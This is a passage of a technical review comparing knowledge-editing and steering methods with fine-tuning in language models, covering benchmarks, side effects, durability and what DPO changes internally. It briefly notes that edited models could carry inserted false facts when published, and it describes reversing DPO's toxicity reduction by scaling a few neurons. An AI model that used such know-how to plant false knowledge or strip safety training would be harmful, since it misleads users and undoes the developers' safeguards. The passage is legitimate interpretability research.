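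The second test targeted CLIP's tendency to be misled by text in images, here a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it. To make the example for the edit, the researchers pasted the typed word onto a picture of a can opener and mapped the word to a blank patch. The edit corrected every such error in their photographs of six household objects. Fine-tuning one layer and those after it also corrected many of the errors, but only with carefully chosen settings. It usually also did damage, for instance by teaching CLIP to associate the text "iPod" with whatever object was in the training picture.

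Both test sets were small, so the researchers also generated a large one. A segmentation model found every instance of some feature, such as wheels, and a second model changed its texture, for example to wood. They gave each method a few altered pictures from one category and tested it on that category and on others:

share of errors corrected = (errors before − errors after) / errors before

If a classifier makes 50 errors before the change and 40 after it, the share of errors corrected is 20 per cent. A negative share means that the method caused more errors than it fixed. In the category that supplied the examples, both methods corrected a fair number of errors. In other categories, editing with three examples often cut errors by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning typically had a negative share, and giving fine-tuning more examples often made this worse.

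The researchers tuned the baselines properly. They tried several learning rates and layers for both approaches, chose the best on separate validation images, and ruled out any setting that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25 per cent.

However, the two approaches received different information. If all the wooden wheels in the training pictures are on cars, a fine-tuned classifier may well learn that wooden wheels mean "car", since that rule fits every example. The edit uses the original picture to make the classifier count a wooden wheel as a wheel. One could also fine-tune a classifier to treat the original and wooden-wheeled pictures alike, but neither baseline did this.

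It is also unclear how much localisation contributed to the edit's success. The researchers chose the layer by trial, and the edit worked better when they matched the two pictures everywhere instead of only where the wheel was. Brown and colleagues later attributed much of the method's success to its low rank. The result shows that a well-chosen objective and a tightly limited change can do far more with three pictures than ordinary fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that the improvement came from knowing the mechanism.

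### ROME, MEMIT and better fine-tuning

Surgery and fine-tuning have been compared most often on editing facts in language models. The usual benchmark is CounterFact, a set of false statements such as "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo". In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) list scores for ROME, MEMIT, earlier fine-tuning baselines and their own improved fine-tuning. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so one low score pulls it down sharply.

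| Job and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One fact at a time, GPT-2 XL** | | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning (FT-L) | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| Improved fine-tuning | 98.6 | 87.3 | 69.0 | 83.1 |
| **10,000 facts, GPT-J** | | | | |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |
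| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| Improved fine-tuning | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 86.5 |

ROME easily beats the older baselines at inserting single facts, and MEMIT easily beats them at inserting 10,000. Limiting how far fine-tuning can move the weights protects facts about neighbouring subjects better than plain fine-tuning does, but it often stops the change from carrying over to new wordings of the fact.

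Gangadhar and Stratos made two changes. They trained the model only to predict the answer, not the words of the prompt, and they added more sentences to the training data. In symbols, they minimised

−Σ log p(answer | prompt)

over the new facts, 15 variants of each prompt with random text in front, and 20 facts per edit that should stay as they were. Their own plain fine-tuning scored 52.8 overall on the 10,000 facts. Predicting only the answer raised this to 54.3, and the extra prompts raised it to 63.7. The unchanged facts then took it to 86.5, mainly by raising specificity from 38.0 to 72.0.

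So fine-tuning had damaged other facts largely because its training data didn't include examples of facts to preserve. ROME and MEMIT use the key covariance to help protect other facts, so in the earlier comparison only they had this kind of information.

The improved method still did worse than ROME at inserting single facts from CounterFact. On ZsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions, it scored higher than both ROME (51.4 to 47.9) and MEMIT (62.0 to 50.8).

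Fine-tuning narrowly beat MEMIT on CounterFact, but it seriously reduced the variety of the model's writing. A measure of variety fell from 622 before the edits to 352 afterwards, which suggests very repetitive text, while MEMIT kept it at 620. When Gangadhar and Stratos added ordinary Wikipedia text to the training, variety recovered to 609, but the overall score slipped to 84.8, just below MEMIT's. MEMIT's text was also closer to reference passages about the new facts. On this benchmark, better fine-tuning closed most of the gap with surgery but did not quite overtake it.

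The improvement required 36 training sentences per edit, or 360,000 in all, and 2 to 2.5 hours of training on eight graphics processors. Single edits took about 1.4 seconds each.

### When the model has to write its own answer

All of those scores come from comparing the probabilities of given answers or checking predictions against them. The drop that Yang and colleagues found when edited models answered freely affected fine-tuning and surgery unequally. Their fine-tuning baseline, FT-M, trains only weights of the kind that surgical methods edit. These are the averages for single edits over three language models and three sets of facts, in per cent:

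| | Efficacy, usual test | Efficacy, free answers | Generalisation, usual test | Generalisation, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 66.2 | 77.8 | 49.2 |
| ROME | 94.0 | 73.1 | 68.7 | 53.7 |
| MEMIT | 94.5 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 57.6 |

Fine-tuning ranks first on both measures in the usual test and last on both when the models answer freely, though the order varies. On CounterFact, FT-M stayed ahead of the other two methods in both Llama models, but on ZsRE it was behind them in all three models.

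FT-M dropped more partly because the fine-tuned models kept writing after they had given the right answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. Others followed the right answer with a false or irrelevant statement. In a test on Llama-3-8B, FT-M scored 100 per cent when the researchers cut each response off at the length of the right answer, and 20.2 per cent when they let the model finish. ROME fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent, and MEMIT from 88.6 to 46.1.

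This looks more like a gap in the training than a failure to learn the fact. When the researchers put task instructions before the question, the three methods scored between 52.8 and 55.6 per cent, even when the models decided when to stop. Surgery's advantage with free answers therefore depends partly on the prompt. It also disappears as edits accumulate. After 1,000 edits in a row, FT-M averaged 40.5 per cent, while ROME and MEMIT were close to zero.

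### Restoring ordinary training

Several of the same researchers then asked why fine-tuning had done so badly. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that editing studies had used fine-tuning in an unusual way. Normally, a model goes through the whole training set several times, in small batches. In editing studies, it trained on one fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next and never returned to earlier ones.

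They trained Llama-3-8B on 1,000 facts this way and divided the facts into five groups by training order. By the end, the model answered 51 per cent of the first group correctly and 96 per cent of the last, so later facts had overwritten earlier ones. When they instead made repeated passes over all the facts, every group ended at 97 per cent or higher. This raised FT-M's overall efficacy from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent, and that of AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant, from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent. Training in larger batches then reduced the damage to general ability.

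FT-L, the constrained baseline from the earlier table, stayed below 1 per cent however it was trained. The tested version trains the model to predict only the last token of the answer, which is little help when the model has to write the whole answer.

Yang and colleagues developed LocFT-BF, which combines ordinary fine-tuning with a search for the best part of the model to train. They compared it with surgical methods after 3,000 edits, scoring the models on free-form answers. Some of the results for Llama-3-8B are below. The ability scores and times are for the ZsRE edits. Ability is the average score on five general tests, which was 57.3 before editing.

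| | ZsRE efficacy | ZsRE generalisation | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalisation | Ability | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 25.7 | 9.90 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.7 | 12.31 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.0 | 0.27 |

LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy on all nine combinations of model and dataset, beating the next best method by an average of 33.7 points. AlphaEdit did reasonably well on Llama, but its efficacy was only 3 to 32 per cent on the other two models.

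The surgical methods generalised better on CounterFact. That benchmark tests generalisation by putting irrelevant text before the prompt, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit use similar text during the edit. Yang and colleagues report that LocFT-BF generalised better than both when it used such text too.

LocFT-BF is fast per edit because it handles many facts together. At 0.27 seconds each, 3,000 facts take about 13 and a half minutes. If one new fact then has to take effect at once, Yang and colleagues' procedure is to add it to the collection and fine-tune again on everything. That could take minutes for a single correction, so the method suits an operator who can apply corrections in batches. The main comparison reports general ability but not answers about neighbouring subjects, where fine-tuning has traditionally been weak.

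Yang and colleagues tried fine-tuning 160 places in Llama-3-8B, five in each of its 32 layers, and training almost any of them inserted the facts nearly perfectly. The choice of place mattered more for new wordings of the facts, where early layers worked better, and for general ability, where later layers did. This fits what Hase and colleagues found with ROME. The best current results for fine-tuning therefore come from limiting the change to one part of the model, but that part is chosen by trial and error rather than from an account of where the model stores facts.

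### Steering text towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work a given concept into their answers, which is a broader job than changing facts. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, a model should mention the bridge while still doing what the user asked.

They used 500 concepts for each setting, and 144 training examples per concept. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is

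3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

with a score of 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that is full of bridges but ignores the question therefore gets nothing. These are average scores for most of the methods:

| Method | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction that a language model wrote, placed before the user's | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | A trained low-rank change to activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
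| LoRA | A trained low-rank change to weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction, trained to detect the concept and produce it | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | One direction, the difference between two average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | One feature's direction | 0.165 |
| Probe | The direction a linear probe uses | 0.098 |

LoReFT, the best of the trained methods, has features of both surgery and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning because the change is learned through training, but it alters activations rather than weights. At the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, ReFT-r1 did better than its average and roughly matched LoRA, scoring 0.633 against 0.637 in the smaller model and 0.630 against 0.602 in the larger. Directions not trained to change the output did much worse.

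A method's success at detecting a concept was a poor guide to how well it could make the model produce that concept. Given one text with the concept and one without, a probe ranked them correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but its direction was almost useless for steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept, the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157.

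They attribute part of the autoencoders' poor result to bad labels, which came from an automatic system that tends to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled the features with a supervised procedure, and the autoencoders then scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark, which supports this explanation.

That moves autoencoders from near the bottom of the ranking to around the level of fine-tuning, but LoRA's average was still far below prompting's. The supervised procedure also needs labelled examples, and part of the appeal of autoencoders is that they discover features without them. Prompting's lead may have grown since, because its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while most other methods' scores barely changed.

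The task favours prompting, because anyone can ask a model to mention a bridge. We can learn less from it about behaviours that a model shows even when told not to. Wang and colleagues' toxicity edit beat the trained baselines they tried, though their LoRA baseline was weak.

### The two approaches side by side

The table covers the three jobs on which researchers have compared fine-tuning with edits based on a model's internal workings. "Measured" marks a result from the direct comparisons above, and "argued" marks a claim those comparisons did not test. All the models date from before 2025.

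| | Changing facts | Changing a classifier's rule | Steering text towards a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Surgery needs one statement per fact and a sample of ordinary text. Fine-tuning needed 15 to 20 extra facts per edit to protect neighbouring ones (measured) | Surgery gets more out of one to three examples (measured) | Surgery could need fewer examples (argued) |
| Compute | Fine-tuning takes under 1 second per fact in bulk, and MEMIT about 10 (measured) | Level, at just over a minute each (measured) | Surgery is cheaper, because it adjusts a single direction (argued) |
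| Efficacy | Surgery is slightly ahead for one fact, and fine-tuning is far ahead for thousands (measured) | Both work in the category that supplied the examples (measured) | Fine-tuning is ahead, and prompting beats both (measured) |
| Generalisation | Mixed, depending on the kind of rewording (measured) | Surgery is well ahead in other categories (measured) | Surgery should hold up better on unusual inputs (argued) |
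| Specificity | Roughly level once fine-tuning includes facts that should not change (measured) | Surgery is ahead (measured) | Surgery should disturb less unrelated behaviour (argued) |

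## What else does an edit change, and does it last?

Edits often have unintended effects, and later training often gradually undoes the edits. Fine-tuning has both problems too, and on some tests they are worse than with editing.

### Shared components

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to edit because it has only one activation. Suppose a neuron fires on both French text and recipes, and later layers use it for both. Turning it down to suppress French also turns it down for recipes, whatever gain the editor chooses.

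Editing a direction instead of a neuron reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, projecting out one removes a fraction c² of the signal along the other. For a similarity of 0.2 that is 4 per cent, which may not matter, but for 0.7 it is 49 per cent.

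Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, found that only about 1 per cent of neurons contribute significantly to a given fact, and that facts with similar relations often depend on the same neurons. Changing the neurons behind one person's birthplace may therefore damage what the model knows about other people's birthplaces.

All the facts about one subject also depend on how the model represents the subject's name. An informal test used ROME to edit a model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. The model then completed "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from" with "Rome".

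Ye and colleagues, who found this kind of spillover with MEMIT, also measured it for ROME and fine-tuning. On other questions about the same subject, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B wrongly preferred the new answer rose from 2.2 per cent to 57.4 per cent with ROME and to 88.2 per cent with fine-tuning. When they asked the original question about a different subject, the rate rose from 10.4 per cent to 15.5 per cent with ROME and to 92.2 per cent with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had learned to give the new answer to almost any similar question. Fine-tuning that includes facts to preserve, as Gangadhar and Stratos recommend, would probably do much better on questions about different subjects.

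### Self-repair

Deleting a component can have little effect because later components make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a seven-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts.

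They also calculated how much each layer contributed directly to the score of the model's answer. If a layer contributes 10 points, ablating it should lower the score by about 10, or by more if later layers also depended on it. But after ablations in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so in this example the score would fall by only about 3.

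Some of the compensation came from later attention layers, which contributed more once the earlier one was gone. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the score of the leading answer, and lowered it less when that answer became weaker. If an early component adds 1 point to the score and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, deleting the early one lowers the score by only 0.3.

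In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same behaviour on ordinary text when they ablated single attention heads in several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the word better without the head.

Part of this repair is just arithmetic. Before a transformer scores the possible next words, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

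change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

Suppose the old score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rescaling has offset more than half of the loss, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30 per cent of a head's contribution on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

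Self-repair can mislead a search for components. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested GPT-2 Small on sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Three attention heads do much of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Normally the model scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John", and ablating all three heads changed this lead by only 0.28. The change was small because eight backup heads made up for the loss, so this test alone would make the three heads seem unimportant. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

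The backups are hard to find in advance because they do little while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head if one only tests heads individually in the intact model. Their method ablates each head with the main heads in place and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a backup above some other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

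Anyone who wants to delete a behaviour should therefore search again after the first deletion. Compensation is less of a problem for fine-tuning, because gradient descent works from the model's final output, which already includes it.

Backups may not be dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups mostly push against the main component even before it is deleted, and that deleting it removes what they were responding to. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They shifted these neurons' activations in steps from the normal value towards the value for the opposite verdict, rather than deleting the neurons.

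As the researchers weakened and then reversed the main neurons' signal, the contributions of 68 of the 81 directions they tested changed roughly linearly. If other components switched on only once the signal was lost, their contributions should have stayed flat and then risen. Of the 68 directions, 52 opposed the main neurons' signal. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B, for example, went from lowering the correct verdict's lead by 2.1 points to raising it by 3.9.

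An earlier result fits this account. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the repair in the sentences about Mary and John to two heads, at least one of which normally lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. It traces the effect to how these heads attend to the names.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a network compensates for the same proportion of a small edit as of a large one, so an editor could predict the compensation by making a small change first. However, they chose directions whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth, which may not be typical. Three of the ten heads they tested in GPT-2 Small also did not fit the pattern, so some backups may still be dormant. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked, so Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 per cent does not apply everywhere.

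### Consequences of a changed fact

When one fact changes, others should change with it. Roi Cohen and co-authors call these further changes ripple effects. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), they test for them with a benchmark called RippleEdits and report that the main editing methods often failed to make them consistently.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes the benchmark's six kinds of test. The table gives an example question of each kind for an edit that adds Ben to Anna's siblings. It also gives scores in per cent from *SUIT* (2025), which tested 100 single edits to facts about well-known subjects.

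| What the test checks | Example | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Ben's sibling? | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| The new fact combined with one about Ben | What is the job of Anna's sibling? | 48.2 | 25.6 |
| The new fact reached through another subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Anna's company? | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Other names for the subject | Who is the sibling of the singer known by Anna's stage name? | 100.0 | 13.1 |
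| Other correct answers | Is Carl still Anna's sibling? | 100.0 | 7.4 |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | Where was Anna born? | 59.7 | 22.0 |

MEMIT's scores on the fourth and fifth tests are so low that its edits may have gone wrong, which makes AlphaEdit's results a better guide to what an edit changes. AlphaEdit preserved the facts about Anna's other siblings but usually missed the logical consequences of the new fact. The zeros in the third row are probably because both methods tie the new fact to a key based on the subject's name. A question that refers to Anna as the founder of her company would normally name the company instead of her. The model would have to work out that the founder is Anna early enough for the edited layers to use that information.

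The method that did best in Cohen and co-authors' tests leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt.

Models handle consequences better when they can work through a question in writing, as they could in Ye and colleagues' chat test. The average scores out of 100 for consistency with the new fact also allow a comparison with fine-tuning:

| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
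|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

Surgery clearly did better than fine-tuning here, partly because fine-tuning damaged the models' writing. On Mistral, fine-tuning cut the fluency score from 98.6 to 21.4, while ROME cut it only to 90.6. The results also suggest that the low scores on RippleEdits partly reflect the way its questions are posed.

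### Many edits in a row

Edits that each do little harm can do a lot together. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used ROME on language models that generate text by gradually refining a whole passage instead of writing from left to right. After 100 successive edits, about 99 per cent of the new facts were still in place. But the specificity score fell from 100 per cent after the first edit to about 67 by the tenth, and was about 73 after the hundredth, so the damage began early and did not grow steadily.

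Over longer sequences, the edits themselves start to fail. Yang and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT were almost useless after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit lasts longer, but *HiEdit* (2026) reports a sharp decline at 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The paper also tested whether models kept the first 500 facts they were given. With the older methods, efficacy, generalisation and specificity for those facts had all fallen significantly after 5,000 edits.

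The way facts are inserted matters as well as their number. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) found that leading methods deteriorated over 10,000 successive edits, while inserting 10,000 facts as one batch still worked. It proposes a weight update that, after each edit, gives exactly the same model as inserting all the edits so far in a single batch. Making corrections one at a time then works as well as the batch method, but no better.

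One cause of the damage is that editing methods protect existing knowledge only approximately. AlphaEdit, for example, estimates the directions that its edits should avoid from a limited sample. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) describes how each edit therefore slightly changes other knowledge, and how these changes accumulate. They accumulate faster if they are in the same direction. Suppose each edit shifts some unrelated output by 0.01 per cent. After 10,000 edits, the total shift is 100 per cent if all the shifts are in the same direction, but typically only about 1 per cent if their directions are random.

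*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to a second cause. A weight matrix amplifies some directions much more than others, and Zhang and colleagues found that a model's general abilities depend closely on the ones it amplifies most. As repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions, the model's general abilities and the success of new edits both declined. Their remedy, REVIVE, protects the strongest directions during each edit. It preserved general abilities much better in tests of up to 20,000 edits. HiEdit, which learns to choose the layers for each edit, also performed well after 20,000 edits.

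Fine-tuning also damages other knowledge over long sequences of edits. *KLOD* (2026) compared three methods on up to 150,000 edits: LocFT-BF, the fine-tuning method that Yang and colleagues developed; UltraEdit, an editing method designed for long sequences; and KLOD itself, which adds terms to the training that discourage changes to the model's other predictions. By the end, specificity had dropped to roughly 10 with UltraEdit, 30 with LocFT-BF and 60 with KLOD. KLOD's efficacy was still around 90, but its specificity had fallen substantially from above 85 at 3,000 edits.

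*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports the longest tests, in which a method called StableEdit made up to 2 million edits in sequence, in groups of 100. At 500,000 edits, StableEdit did better than UltraEdit on every reported measure in three models. This compares it with only one other method, and the models may still have been damaged.

Training a model on stories that put new facts in context may also help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) tested this over five successive batches. The model lost only a modest amount of what it had learned from earlier batches, and its MMLU score did not fall. However, five batches is a much easier test than thousands of separate edits.

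### Further training

Developers often fine-tune a model again for a new task, and this can erase earlier edits even when the new training data has nothing to do with them. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training. The table shows efficacy in per cent for 100 edits to ordinary factual questions, before and after they trained the models on commonsense reasoning:

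| Model and editing method | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Fine-tuning with LoRA weakened the edits in every case reported. Full fine-tuning destroyed most of the edits in Llama 2 but hardly affected those in GPT-J. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's edits last because its feed-forward matrices are larger, but by their figures they are only about 14 per cent larger than Llama 2's, so size is probably not the main reason. Larger sets of edits were often more fragile. With 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, LoRA cut efficacy from 89.8 to 50.0 per cent.

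AlphaEdit's edits usually faded more than MEMIT's. To protect existing knowledge, AlphaEdit writes in directions that this knowledge doesn't use. Cheng and colleagues think its edits fade more because later training can overwrite those directions without hurting performance on the task being trained.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared inserted facts with facts a model had learned in its original training. They edited 50 facts in GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned the model on unrelated material, and also tested it on 100 unedited facts. It still knew about 80 per cent of the unedited facts. An unedited model kept a similar share after the same fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone causes some forgetting.

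Inserted facts, including those that Wen and Zhang inserted by fine-tuning a single layer, generally survived later training less well than old ones. Which method's edits lasted longest depended on the later training data. ROME's edits were among the least durable after training on web pages, film reviews or instructions, but they lasted best after training on short factual statements, whereas facts inserted by fine-tuning lasted poorly. Neither approach made new facts as durable as old ones across all the tasks.

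One of their examples shows an edit fading. GPT-2 XL correctly completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft", with a probability of 0.258. ROME changed the answer to "Apple", with a probability of 0.992. During further training on web pages, the probability of "Apple" fell to 0.297 after 0.4 of a pass through the data and to 0.049 after 1.2 passes. By the end, the model's most probable answer was "Intel" rather than the original "Microsoft". Cheng and colleagues also saw models settle on a third answer. An operator therefore can't count on further training to restore the answer a model gave before an edit.

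Wen and Zhang think inserted facts are fragile because they sit in a few layers and depend on one phrasing, whereas original training spreads a fact more widely. As evidence, they edited the first layer of a 48-layer model and then trained only the layers after the fortieth. The inserted facts then lasted as well as the original ones. But freezing most of the model slows training and limits what the model can learn.

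By contrast, Cheng and colleagues reported that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training the whole model. But several of their Llama 2 figures for this test match the GPT-2 XL figures in their main results, so the finding needs checking.

Both studies tested inserted facts, and removed knowledge may behave differently. In Guo and colleagues' relearning test, retraining on some of the removed facts also brought back some knowledge of the others.

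Whether edits last also matters for security, because someone could insert false facts into a model and publish it for others to build on. Further training may remove such edits, but full fine-tuning left edits to GPT-J almost intact.

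## What does fine-tuning change inside a model, and can the two be combined?

Where researchers have looked inside fine-tuned models, training has mostly left existing mechanisms in place and changed how strongly the model uses them. Behaviour that fine-tuning seems to have removed may therefore be easy to bring back. Some newer methods combine fine-tuning with surgery by using interpretability to decide what training may change and gradient descent to compute the change.

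### How preference training lowers toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changes GPT-2 medium. They first trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for feed-forward neurons whose output weights pointed in the same direction as the probe. When one of these neurons fires, it makes insults and swear words more probable. Subtracting a multiple of one such neuron's output weights from the last layer's activations cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

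DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. Afterwards, every set of parameters in the model, including the toxic neurons' weights, still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. This suggests that DPO did not delete those neurons, since deleting them should have changed their weights a lot.

The input to the toxic neurons had changed. A neuron's activation depends on k · x, where k is its list of input weights and x is the residual stream. For example, if k is (1, 0) and x is (2, 1), k · x is 2 and the neuron fires. If training then shifts the stream by (−1.8, 0), k · x falls to 0.2 and the neuron almost stops firing, although its own weights haven't changed.

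The shift came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, and most of these neurons were inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually has an activation slightly below zero, so it still adds a small negative multiple of its output weights to the residual stream. Training had moved most of these output weights in the direction opposite to the shift, so multiplying them by negative activations moved the stream in the direction of the shift.

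Lee and colleagues then undid the effect of the training by multiplying the input weights of seven toxic neurons by 10. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, with no rise in perplexity. In the example above, this would raise k · x from 0.2 back to 2.

Their account gives the toxic neurons the main role. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested it on four models by setting only those neurons to their average activations after DPO. The table shows toxicity scores from a different classifier, so they are not comparable with the scores above:

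| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 most toxic neurons set to their values after DPO | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All neurons that became less toxic set to their values after DPO | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Activations scaled by 1% | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

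The toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more. Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a net reduction in toxicity.

Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that became less toxic into four groups, by whether their output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation is positive or negative. All four groups appeared in every model, which is unsurprising because every neuron has to fall into one of them. More usefully, the researchers found that DPO's effect came from more than one group, since toxicity kept falling as they added each group in turn.

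They used this to write an edit that imitates DPO without any training:

a′ = a − 0.01 × s × |a|

Here a is a neuron's activation, and s is 1 if the neuron's output weights point towards toxicity and −1 if they point away. The edit therefore shifts each neuron's activation by 1 per cent, always in the less toxic direction. They applied this edit to the 55 per cent of neurons in each group most closely aligned with the probe's direction or its opposite. The results, in the last row of the table, match DPO's on Llama and beat them on the other models.

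The edit also raised perplexity less than DPO did, but it did worse on a test of how much the model's text overlaps with the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Llama scored 0.225 on this test before any change, 0.221 after DPO and 0.196 after the edit. The edit has to run at inference time because its multiplier depends on whether the activation is positive or negative, and no fixed matrix can do that.

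Turning up seven toxic neurons restored the toxicity in GPT-2, which seems to conflict with the other study's finding that toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect. The likely explanation is that turning up a few neurons tenfold can overwhelm a change DPO made elsewhere, much as an edit to a fact at one layer can override the other layers.

### Skills that survive underneath

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers trained on artificial tasks, so that they knew which skills each model had. One model learned to count how often a given letter appears in a string, with many training examples for *a* and almost none for *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The model could get these right by counting *a*, which it could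 already do, and adding one.

Jain and colleagues call the extra step a wrapper. If fine-tuning only added a wrapper, removing it should restore the old skill. They deleted 5 to 15 neurons, and the model went back to counting "a" correctly while its accuracy on "b" fell. This worked when they had fine-tuned with a low learning rate. With a higher rate, fine-tuning sometimes damaged the original skill as well.

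The researchers ran a more realistic test on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop using plot twists, and the most effective procedure cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 per cent. A model whose original training data contained no twists also used them in 12 per cent of its stories, so the two looked alike by this measure. The researchers then trained both to write twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model used them in 44 or 56 per cent of its stories, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31 per cent for the other model. Fine-tuning had evidently not removed everything the first model had learned about twists.

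A wrapper of a few neurons is very different from the small changes DPO makes throughout the model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from DPO's penalty for moving far from the model's original predictions, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually include. Such a penalty would favour many tiny changes over a few large ones. But the models and tasks also differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible guess.

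### Strengthening a mechanism

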